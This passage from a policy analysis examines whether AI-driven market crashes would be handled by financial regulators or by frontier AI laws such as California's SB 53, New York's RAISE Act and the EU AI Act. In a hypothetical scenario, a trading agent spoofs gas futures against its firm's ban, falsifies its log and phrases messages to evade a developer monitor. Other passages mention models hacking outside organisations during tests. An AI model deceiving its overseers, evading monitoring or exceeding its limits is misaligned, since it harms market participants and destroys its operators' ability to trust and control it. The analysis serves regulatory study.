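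Neither the British nor the EU system offers much help during a crash if the AI developer has not already been designated. In Britain, the Treasury must consult the regulators and hear the company's objections before it can designate it.

### The case for technology-neutral rules

Britain regulates finance by results and mostly avoids separate rules for each technology. The banking lobby group UK Finance's *Response to the Treasury Committee call for evidence on AI* (2025) argued that existing rules already govern algorithmic trading. Firms respond with order checks, kill switches, human oversight and yearly validation. On this view, a regulator should care whether a trading system causes disorder, regardless of whether it is a language model or a spreadsheet.

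Markets in 2026 gave this argument some support. The Financial Policy Committee found evidence in South Korea that exchange-traded funds using borrowed money can deepen falls in share prices when they rebalance. Their design requires them to sell after prices drop, much as portfolio insurers did in 1987. A rule aimed only at AI would not affect these funds, but a limit on forced selling could cover both them and AI trading agents.

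The usual reply is that technology-neutral rules still rest on assumptions about technology, including that someone at the firm will understand the system and step in when it goes wrong. Breeden questioned that assumption in June and said regulators might need more sophisticated ways to govern AI agents and hold people accountable for them. Yearly validation is also a weak check on a hosted model that can change several times between tests.

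Regulators could address these weaknesses without a separate law for AI developers by tightening the existing neutral rules, for example by requiring a new test whenever an important component changes. The independent Mills Review, which the FCA commissioned, also favoured building on what exists. It expected AI to run much of the critical infrastructure of financial services by 2030 and, according to HSF Kramer's summary, urged closer coordination between the existing resilience regimes. A fault shared by several developers' models would be harder to address, because each firm could pass a neutral test and still sell at the same moment as all the others.

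International work has also concentrated on financial firms. On June 10, 2026, the Financial Stability Board, which Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey chairs, began consulting on sound practices for the responsible adoption of AI. The consultation was still open when Breeden cited it at the end of the month. The Financial Policy Committee did not mention a final version when it discussed AI in November, so it is uncertain whether the board had finished the work by December. The practices would not be binding, because the board cannot make law. They are also meant for financial institutions that use AI, so they would affect developers mainly through the contract terms their financial customers asked for.

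## Claude Mythos in 2026: financial authorities ask for action on model release

The best recent evidence against absorption concerns a cyber risk rather than a market crash. In April 2026 the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in bank chiefs to discuss Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview. By late August Andrew Bailey, writing as chair of the Financial Stability Board, was urging governments to act on how developers release such models, whether to financial firms or to anyone else. No financial authority has turned this proposal into a rule.

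### The meeting of April 7

Anthropic had found in its own tests that Mythos Preview could discover unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser, faster than any person or existing tool. It withheld the model from the public and gave supervised access to a group of companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could find and repair flaws first. Anthropic announced this programme, Project Glasswing, on April 7.

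The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met at the Treasury with the heads of Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Wells Fargo, Morgan Stanley and Bank of America. They had also invited JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon, who could not attend. According to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026), the officials wanted to make sure that banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions to defend their systems. Some of these sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the worry was about the whole financial system and had nothing to do with the administration's dispute with Anthropic. The Bank of Canada met with Canada's major banks about Mythos three days later.

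There is no public sign that Bessent or Powell asked anything of Anthropic at the meeting. On April 10 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, told Fox News that the government's precautions included Anthropic "agreeing to hold back the public release of the model" while officials studied the risks. Hassett made this sound like a deal with the government, but Anthropic's own test results gave it a reason to wait, and it held the model back voluntarily in either case.

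The meeting produced no rule, written record or public statement, according to *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, a Yale Journal on Regulation essay by Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's candidate at Cornell Law School. Bessent and Powell did not publicly cite any legal power for the meeting, and they needed none to invite bankers.

Shah argues that the meeting could still have legal effects, but only for the banks. Directors of companies registered in Delaware must respond to serious warning signs, and after a cyberattack shareholders could argue that a personal warning from the Treasury Secretary was one. Investors could complain that a bank's public filings, which must describe material cyber risks, left out what its chief executive knew. The Federal Trade Commission could argue that the warning made a company's security unreasonable, although this claim looks weak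 because the commission's statute exempts banks themselves. Without a written record, neither side could easily prove what the officials had told the banks.

Shah wants the financial regulators and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, to issue guidance on when officials should call future meetings. The guidance would require the heads of large banks, and of some energy and healthcare organisations, to attend. Officials would then send them a written summary for their boards' risk committees. Even this proposal includes no requirements for the developer whose model caused the alarm.

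### Advice for banks and an order for Anthropic

British authorities also focused on financial firms. In May the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience. They judged that current models could already do more than a skilled practitioner, at greater speed and lower cost. They told regulated firms to ensure their boards understood the risk, to fix flaws faster, to check software from suppliers and open-source projects, and to prepare to recover quickly from an attack. In a footnote they said the statement was "not intended to introduce new expectations".

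President Trump's executive order of June 2 created a voluntary framework for developers' contact with the government before release, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that developers may give the government access to their most powerful models up to 30 days before a wider release. It lists the US Treasury among the agencies with tasks under the order. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that the order requires no licence or prior approval.

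The US Treasury therefore has a part in a scheme for frontier models, whatever industry uses them. But officials decide which models the scheme covers by testing their cyber capabilities, as JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) explains. Leading thousands of trading agents to treat the same false headline as true would not in itself bring a model under the scheme.

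Ten days later Anthropic received a binding order from the Commerce Department. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic responded by disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone late that Friday. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the government did not publish the order, which Anthropic said cited "national security authorities". The Commerce Department ended the order on June 30, according to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert. The order shows that the US government can restrict a model quickly, but it did so using a trade power that no financial regulator holds.

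The leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, took up the subject at their June summit in Evian, France. In their *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), they asked finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" AI's opportunities and risks with supervisors, financial institutions and technology companies. They also asked the G7's cyber expert group to share more information and identify best practices, but they did not ask anyone to write new rules.

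Some of the talks at Evian were about widening access rather than tightening control. The heads of several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, joined G7 leaders to discuss access to frontier models, according to the G7 Research Group (2026). iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reported that the leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to let other countries use advanced American models. Holding a model back keeps it from attackers, but also from foreign banks that want to search their own systems for flaws.

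### Bailey's letter to the G20

Bailey went further than the G7 in a letter dated August 28 to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, which includes China, India and Brazil as well as the G7 countries. Before he wrote, several developers had disclosed that their models had hacked outside organisations during security tests. He said many jurisdictions lacked "protocols in place to manage the development, release and deployment" of advanced frontier models, and that this increased risks "for the financial sector and beyond" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*).

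In *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns* (Vasques, 2026), Bailey calls for "safe and responsible model release and deployment on a global basis". He says steps to support this should be a priority and would benefit all sectors of the economy. If a government responded with binding rules on release, it would be regulating frontier AI. Because the request came from the head of the main international body of financial authorities, it is the strongest point against the idea that financial regulators always handle such problems themselves.

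But Bailey addressed his request to jurisdictions in general, not to financial regulators specifically. PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability* interprets the letter as a call for financial regulators to push safety controls "further upstream", from banks to developers. That fairly describes where Bailey wanted controls, but not whom he asked to act. In its press release, the Financial Stability Board (2026) gave no example of an "appropriate" step, such as a licence or a compulsory test, and promised only to look at what it could do "within its mandate and expertise".

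Bailey's more detailed advice was for financial firms and their technology suppliers. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) reports that he wanted them to prepare for disruption at many firms at once. He also wanted them to be able to restore critical systems from "bare metal", which means rebuilding them on empty machines.

According to a summary by Regulation Tomorrow, a legal news site, Bailey's letter also raised concerns about investors who borrow to buy shares, exchange-traded funds that use borrowed money, and momentum strategies, which buy what has risen and sell what has fallen. He warned that borrowing could make a market fall worse. AI agents that sell into a falling market would add to this danger, but in the summary Bailey connects frontier models with cyberattacks, not with trading.

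### What the G20 did with it

The ministers and governors met in Asheville, North Carolina, on August 31 and September 1. According to the US Treasury's *G20 Chair's Statement* (2026), they recognised that AI posed risks, including some specific to finance, and looked forward to the Financial Stability Board's paper on sound practices for adopting AI. The statement did not mention model release. China rejected four of its paragraphs, but these dealt with energy and trade, global imbalances and government debt, so China's objections do not explain the omission. *Promising Progress from the G20 Finance Ministerial Meeting at Asheville* (Kirton, 2026) concluded that the finance officials had largely left AI to the G20's innovation ministers, who began meeting nearby on September 1.

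*FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) reports that the Financial Stability Board finalised its sound practices in time for the next G20 finance meeting on October 15. The practices give advice on adopting AI but set no rules on releasing it. On October 16 Japan's finance minister said the G7 planned tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an imaginary crisis, but EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) reported that the G7 had set no date. In November the Financial Stability Board made AI one of its priorities for 2027, according to 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026). By early December none of this work had produced a binding rule on model release. G20 leaders can return to the subject in Miami on December 14 and 15.

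### Why cyber risk led to the model

For trading agents, by contrast, officials have talked mainly about market controls, such as the circuit breakers and kill switches that Sarah Breeden suggested in June. The responses differ partly because attackers can use a model against a bank that has never bought it. Rules on how banks choose and test their own AI don't address those attackers, and neither does supplier oversight, which covers what a developer sells to financial firms.

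A herding crash also hurts people who don't use the model. A pension fund with only human managers loses money when agents push prices down. But the agents can cause this loss only by placing orders, and every order on a US stock exchange passes through a broker or another firm that the SEC supervises. Regulators therefore already control a checkpoint between the model and the people it harms, which a hacker would not have to pass through. On a crypto exchange outside financial regulation, that checkpoint would be missing, and the case for regulating the model's developer would be stronger.

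Release is also a single decision by one company. By waiting, Anthropic gave other companies time to repair their software before similar models appeared. The danger of herding depends much more on what happens after release, including how many agents use the model, how much money they control and what their owners tell them to do. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, the same model was nearly harmless with few agents but reliably caused a crash with many, so testing the model alone could not have distinguished the safe market from the dangerous one.

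An update to a model that thousands of agents already use is closer to the Mythos case, because one company's decision changes all of them at once. Even then, a financial regulator could ask for advance notice without delaying the update for other industries.

Withdrawing a whole model could itself disturb a market, as a kill switch could. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 late on a Friday, after the US stock market had closed. Disabling them during trading hours would have been riskier if many market makers had relied on one of those models.

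Banks also cannot remove the cyber danger on their own, because they depend on software that other companies write. One of the flaws Mythos Preview found had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Regulators make banks hold capital against losses from cyberattacks, but this does not fix the flaws in the software. Financial firms can do far more about dangers in trading, because brokers can block orders and exchanges can halt the market.

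Those controls would not correct the model's mistake, so the agents might start selling again when trading resumed. Regulators could tell brokers to keep the agents disconnected until the developer fixed the model, if someone could identify which agents used it. That would be much harder if most of the leading models made the same mistake, and the argument for rules on developers would then be nearly as strong as it was for Mythos.

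Timing also mattered, because Anthropic's tests gave officials a named model and specific flaws to worry about before any bank had suffered. Martin reported that even in September, nobody had seen widespread attacks using the newly disclosed flaws. After a trading crash, investigators would first have to find out which models the agents had used, and by then the SEC might already have tightened its price bands. In 2010, it introduced trading pauses within five weeks of that year's crash.

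Finally, cybersecurity had institutions outside finance that were ready to act. Anthropic had been consulting CISA before April 7, and the Commerce Department already had export controls. Research on joint selling by trading agents has no comparable sponsor outside the financial authorities. A crash could still involve the security agencies if a foreign government had planted the false headline, or if the fault that misled the agents also appeared in systems at hospitals and power companies.

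## Four imagined crashes tested against frontier AI laws

If existing laws on frontier AI covered a market crash, governments could act against a model's developer without passing new ones. California and New York have such laws, and the EU's AI Act includes duties for developers of general-purpose models. Lawmakers wrote all three mainly with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control in mind. Most trading crashes would fall outside the two American laws, which expressly exclude falls in share value, but the EU law could cover more of them.

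### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It covers foundation models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which means about five to eight companies according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?*

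The key term is "catastrophic risk". The statute, in the copy at AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to a very large loss in a single incident. The loss must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. The model must also do one of three things:

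- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or that would, if a human did it, be murder, assault, extortion or theft, including theft by false pretense
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A large loss is therefore not enough. A model that cost investors $5 billion through bad advice or market manipulation would not qualify, because neither is on the list.

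Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These include harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, which a crash would rarely cause directly.

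New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now closely matches California's law. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) are almost word for word the same as California's.

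The two states differ most in who receives the reports. New York is creating an office for frontier AI inside its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Under the amending bill published by the New York State Senate, from 2028 the office must report every year and may recommend changes to the act. After a crash, officials who already work alongside financial supervisors could not stretch the definition's present wording to cover market harm, but they could propose adding it.

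Federal law has not displaced either statute. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation. Only an act of Congress or a court ruling, not an executive order, can override a state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years. Congress has not passed it.

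### Whether lost market value is damage to property

A fall in the value of shares does not count as property loss in either state. SB 53 defines property to include intangible property, which would normally cover shares, but a separate section excludes "loss of value of equity." New York has the same rule, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1423 Loss of equity* (2026). Neither statute includes a reason, but legislators probably wanted to prevent a modest cyberattack from becoming a catastrophe in law simply because the victim's share price fell afterwards.

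Government bonds are a harder case because they are debt, which the exclusion does not mention. One could argue that the legislature would not have needed to exclude equity if a fall in price never counted as damage, so a fall in the price of other assets does count. The opposing argument is that an investor whose bond has dropped from $100 to $94 still owns the same bond, with the same promised payments, so the bond has been neither damaged nor lost.

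An investor who had to sell has a better case. A fund that sells bonds once worth $10 billion for 6 percent less loses $600 million, and two such funds would together pass the $1 billion threshold. But the buyers may have gained as much when prices recovered, and the statutes contain no rule on whether to subtract such gains.

An earlier draft of SB 53 might have settled the point. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, it counted "damage to rights in money or property". A forced sale at a low price fits that wording more easily than the final version, which refers only to property.

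### Systemic risk in the EU

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines a systemic risk more loosely. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU's single market because of the models' reach, or because of harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the products other companies build on the models. Examples in the Act's introductory recitals include disruption of critical sectors and harm to economic security.

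A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how developers can comply. Developers who sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means distorting what people believe or do, so a false price signal aimed at other trading programs would not fit well. But signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the code's examples include threats to economic security. A developer could already assess joint selling by trading agents as a threat of that kind.

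The Act's definition of a serious incident is narrower. It covers death or serious harm to health, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, "serious harm to property or the environment", and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Stock exchanges and clearing houses can count as critical infrastructure under EU law, but an exchange that halts trading for five minutes and reopens has not suffered irreversible disruption. The Act does not specify whether a trading loss counts as harm to property, and it has no exclusion for shares.

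The Act's list of high-risk uses, which carry stricter duties, does not include trading. In finance, the list covers judging people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance. The European Commission can add uses to the list, but only within the areas it already covers, and only for dangers to health, safety or fundamental rights. Risks to market stability would be difficult to fit within those limits.

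| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2025 for general-purpose models |
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | Presumed systemic above 10²⁵ |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Lost share value | Excluded | Excluded | Not mentioned |
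| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Can the authority stop a dangerous model? | No | No, but a large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file | Yes, the Commission can restrict or recall it |

The four crashes below are invented. No court or regulator has applied these laws to a market crash, so the conclusions are inferences from the wording of the laws and from how authorities handled past crises.

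### A half-hour crash in bank shares

At 11:10 one morning, a forged letter from a regulator circulates online. Agents running on five companies' models sell the shares of 40 mid-sized American banks, together worth $200 billion. By 11:25 the shares have fallen 30 percent, and by 11:40 they have recovered almost all of the loss.

Exchanges would act first because their price bands work automatically. However, a fall spread over 15 minutes might trigger few pauses. Exchange officials would then decide which trades to cancel, and brokers could disconnect customers' agents. The SEC could approve new trading rules within weeks, as it did in 2010.

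Proving that the models caused the crash would be slow. The audit trail would show which accounts sold, but not which of them AI agents controlled. Investigators would have to get that information from brokers, subpoena five developers for their logs, and match the logs to the trades by time. They could also give each model the forged letter again to see whether the model would sell. Even then, each developer could reply that four rival models and many people had acted on the same forgery.

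At the low point, investors would have lost $60 billion on paper, 60 times the threshold in the state laws, but none of the loss would count because all of it is in equity. The models also did nothing on the statutory list. In the EU, an investor who sold at the bottom might claim serious harm to property, but the exchanges kept working and prices recovered.

Financial regulators would very probably handle this crash. They might slow down agents' orders, require a second source before an agent trades on news, or make brokers record which model placed an order. This forecast is most likely to be wrong if depositors see their bank's shares fall by a third and withdraw their money that afternoon, because the bank could then fail even though its share price had recovered.

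### A sell-off in Treasury bonds after a model update

Nine hedge funds and bond dealers run trading agents on the same model, which its developer updates on a Wednesday night. On Thursday the new version misreads a routine revision of the inflation figures as a sharp rise, and the agents sell long-term US government bonds. Prices drop 6 percent. Lenders demand more collateral from indebted funds, which sell bonds to raise it. The Federal Reserve buys $120 billion of bonds over the next week, and the market recovers.

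This case is further from what firms do now than the first, because wholesale firms would have to let generative AI trade directly. The SEC's price bands do not cover government bonds either, so the Federal Reserve would have to act first. It can buy these bonds without asking Congress.

There would be unusually good evidence that the model caused the selling. The selling began the morning after an update, and firms still using the old version would not have joined in. Investigators could give both versions the same inflation figures and compare their decisions, though they would need the developer's help to get the old version.

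Realised losses on bonds might well pass $1 billion, and the equity exclusion would not apply. The crash would still fall outside both state laws, because the agents made a bad judgement while acting within their instructions. That could change if a fund ordered its agent to stop and the agent kept selling through another account, since the agent would then have evaded its user's control.

The EU definition fits much better. One faulty update spread through the products of many firms and threatened economic security. The developer could object that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models, because simple formulas led investors to sell together in 1987. The Commission could respond by citing Ross and colleagues' experiment, which linked shared errors to capability, but this is weak support. The Commission could demand documents, evaluate the model and, if it found a serious enough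 risk, require changes.

The most likely new rule is a form of supplier oversight, such as requiring the developer to warn financial customers before updates and to keep old versions available. This is because the central bank had to step in, investigators could name one supplier, and the rule would not affect the model's other users. Britain could designate the developer as a critical third party. American bank regulators might try to extend their existing rules for companies that serve banks, but covering suppliers to hedge funds would probably require a new statute. Congress could instead choose a broader law on developers, particularly if the same update had also caused trouble in hospitals.

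### An agent that manipulates prices and hides it

A trading firm tells its agent to earn steady profits in natural gas futures and never to place orders it intends to cancel. The agent discovers that such orders are profitable and places them for three weeks, spreading them across several accounts and recording false reasons in its log. Then other traders' programs react to one of its large fake orders, and the price falls 12 percent in ten minutes. The other traders lose $40 million.

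The exchange would probably notice first, since its surveillance system is designed to detect this pattern. It could fine the firm and cut off its access. The CFTC would then investigate, but its spoofing cases usually depend on showing that someone intended to cancel the orders, and here the only person involved had forbidden spoofing. The CFTC might have to argue instead that the firm had supervised the agent badly.

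Investigators would find it easier to establish the model's part in this crash than in the bank-share crash, because only one agent was involved and its log contradicted its orders. It would be harder to find out why the agent behaved that way. The developer's training might be at fault, or the firm might have rewarded profit so heavily that the agent learned to disregard the ban. The developer and the firm would each have an incentive to blame the other.

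This crash has the smallest loss of the four and fits frontier law most closely. The agent evaded its user's control, which is on the statutory list, and futures are not equity. The $40 million loss is far below the $1 billion threshold, so it is not a catastrophe under either state law. But the definition of catastrophic risk covers harm that could foreseeably happen, and a regulator could argue that the same behaviour at a larger firm might pass the threshold.

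Whether the developer had to report the incident could depend on whom the agent deceived. The rule on deception covers deceiving the developer, so it would not apply if the agent misled only the trading firm. If the developer ran a monitor to catch misuse and the agent worded its messages to get past it, the developer might have to report within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, even though the loss was small. This would apply only if the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

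California's emergency office could review the developer's report and pass it to the legislature or the federal government, but the report would not stop the model. The attorney general could seek a penalty if the developer failed to file the report or broke its own published safety framework. In the EU, signatories to the code must always assess four risks, including loss of control, so the developer would have to reconsider its earlier assessment.

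The trading firm would most likely face a penalty under existing market rules, and the developer a safety inquiry under existing frontier laws. New frontier rules are more likely here than in the other three cases if investigators trace the crash to the model's training. A model that ignores a ban and falsifies its records is a problem for customers in any industry, so a rule limited to finance would leave most of them unprotected.

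### An AI company's own investing agent

An AI company adds an investing agent to its monthly subscription, and 300,000 customers let it trade in their accounts at eight brokers. One afternoon, its research tool accepts a fabricated company filing as real. The agents sell shares for $2.8 billion that were worth $4 billion that morning, and the price recovers only half of its fall. Agent accounts in 2026 were far smaller.

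The company could act fastest, by switching off trading for every customer within minutes. No regulator could do that as quickly, because each broker would see only its own customers' orders. Exchanges could halt the shares, and brokers could disconnect the agents one by one.

The company would also hold nearly all the evidence, including records of the fabricated filing, the model version, each customer's instructions and every order. The SEC could subpoena these records in an investigation, but the company would have the most to lose from them, so in this case a duty to preserve logs could matter more than a new power to demand them.

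Customers would have lost $1.2 billion in cash. California's attorney general could argue that this was lost money, not lost "value of equity", but the customers lost it because the shares fell, so a court would probably apply the exclusion. The argument would make little difference, because trading on a false document is not on the law's list of conduct. The EU's definition of systemic risk could apply if the product had enough European users.

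Supplier oversight would not help much either, because the company sells to the public, not to the brokers. The SEC would more likely argue that a company that chooses trades for individual customers is an investment adviser and must register. An EU regulator could make a similar argument, since managing clients' portfolios at the manager's discretion already requires a licence there.

The most likely result is sectoral regulation that treats an AI company as a financial adviser. The SEC might require the company to test the product, keep records and limit how fast its agents sell. Such a new rule would bind a model developer, so the crash would not be absorbed in the strict sense. But the developer could keep selling the same model to hospitals and software companies without any new duty.

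### Frontier legislation in December 2026

One frontier AI bill already before Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), grew out of a broader draft called the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it on July 23, and Democrat Lori Trahan is one of five original cosponsors. It would require safety plans, independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of these duties is specific to finance. The bill will expire when this Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

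Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a summary of Politico's reporting. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Treasury bond crash would fail that test however much money it cost. The gas futures case might fail too, since the agent evaded the trading firm's controls and not necessarily the developer's. The draft would also override some state AI laws.

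Safety advocates objected strongly. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. Within days Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined broader legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It would combine risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside AI companies, limits on how fast AI may build its own successors, and a slower pace of development overall. He focused mainly on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, but some of the measures could still help with trading. An evaluator with an employee's access could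 compare how a model reacts to economic news before and after an update, as investigators would need to do in the Treasury bond case. But an evaluator inside one company could not test whether rival models make the same mistake.

Opponents accuse Amodei of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used that phrase about the November plan. In October, Sacks had complained that the computing threshold in Anthropic's draft, 10²⁵ operations, would eventually cover small startups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

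Critics who want stricter rules have a related complaint. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and rejected industry self-regulation. The October draft gives some support to the charge of self-interest, because it would have limited when the government could block Anthropic's models. The November outline is harder to explain by self-interest alone, since outside evaluators and a slower pace would also constrain Anthropic.

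Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January. Federal legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*), and Democratic leaders have joined calls for a bill. A bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto. Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and Amodei's latest proposals met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*).

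### Whether a crash would carry a bill through

In Birkland's account of disasters, a shock helps the groups that are ready to use it, and supporters of frontier legislation are much better prepared than anyone was in 2010 to push for a law on trading software. They have a bipartisan bill and allies in the incoming majority, and the public is already uneasy about AI. If newspapers named a particular model in a crash, the bill could gain votes even if it would not have prevented the crash. Crises have helped unrelated provisions pass before, as the 2008 crisis did with the ban on spoofing.

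Frontier AI laws would be at a disadvantage because Congress usually acts more slowly than financial regulators. It took 22 months to pass the Dodd-Frank Act after Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, while the SEC can change trading rules in weeks. By the time a frontier AI bill reached a vote, regulators might already have fixed the visible problem, and opponents could ask why software companies and hospitals should bear compliance costs because of a trading accident.

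The crash in bank shares would therefore probably produce hearings but no frontier law. The investing agent case would help a bill on financial advice more than one on frontier models. The Treasury bond crash would give frontier legislation a real chance, because central bank support would keep Congress involved for longer, though a narrower bill on suppliers would compete with it. The gas futures case fits the existing drafts best but is too small to hold Congress's attention. A frontier bill would have its best chance if an agent defied its instructions, as in the gas futures case, and caused losses large enough to need public money, as in the Treasury bond case.

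Passing one of these bills might not bring the next herding crash under frontier AI law. To cover such a crash, a bill that copied California's definition would have to add serious disruption of financial markets to the list of conduct and narrow the exclusion for equity. Both changes would be difficult to draft, because the stock market often loses far more than $1 billion in value on an ordinary day. Legislators would need a measure of disruption that did not depend on price alone, such as the failure of a clearing house or the need for emergency lending by a central bank.
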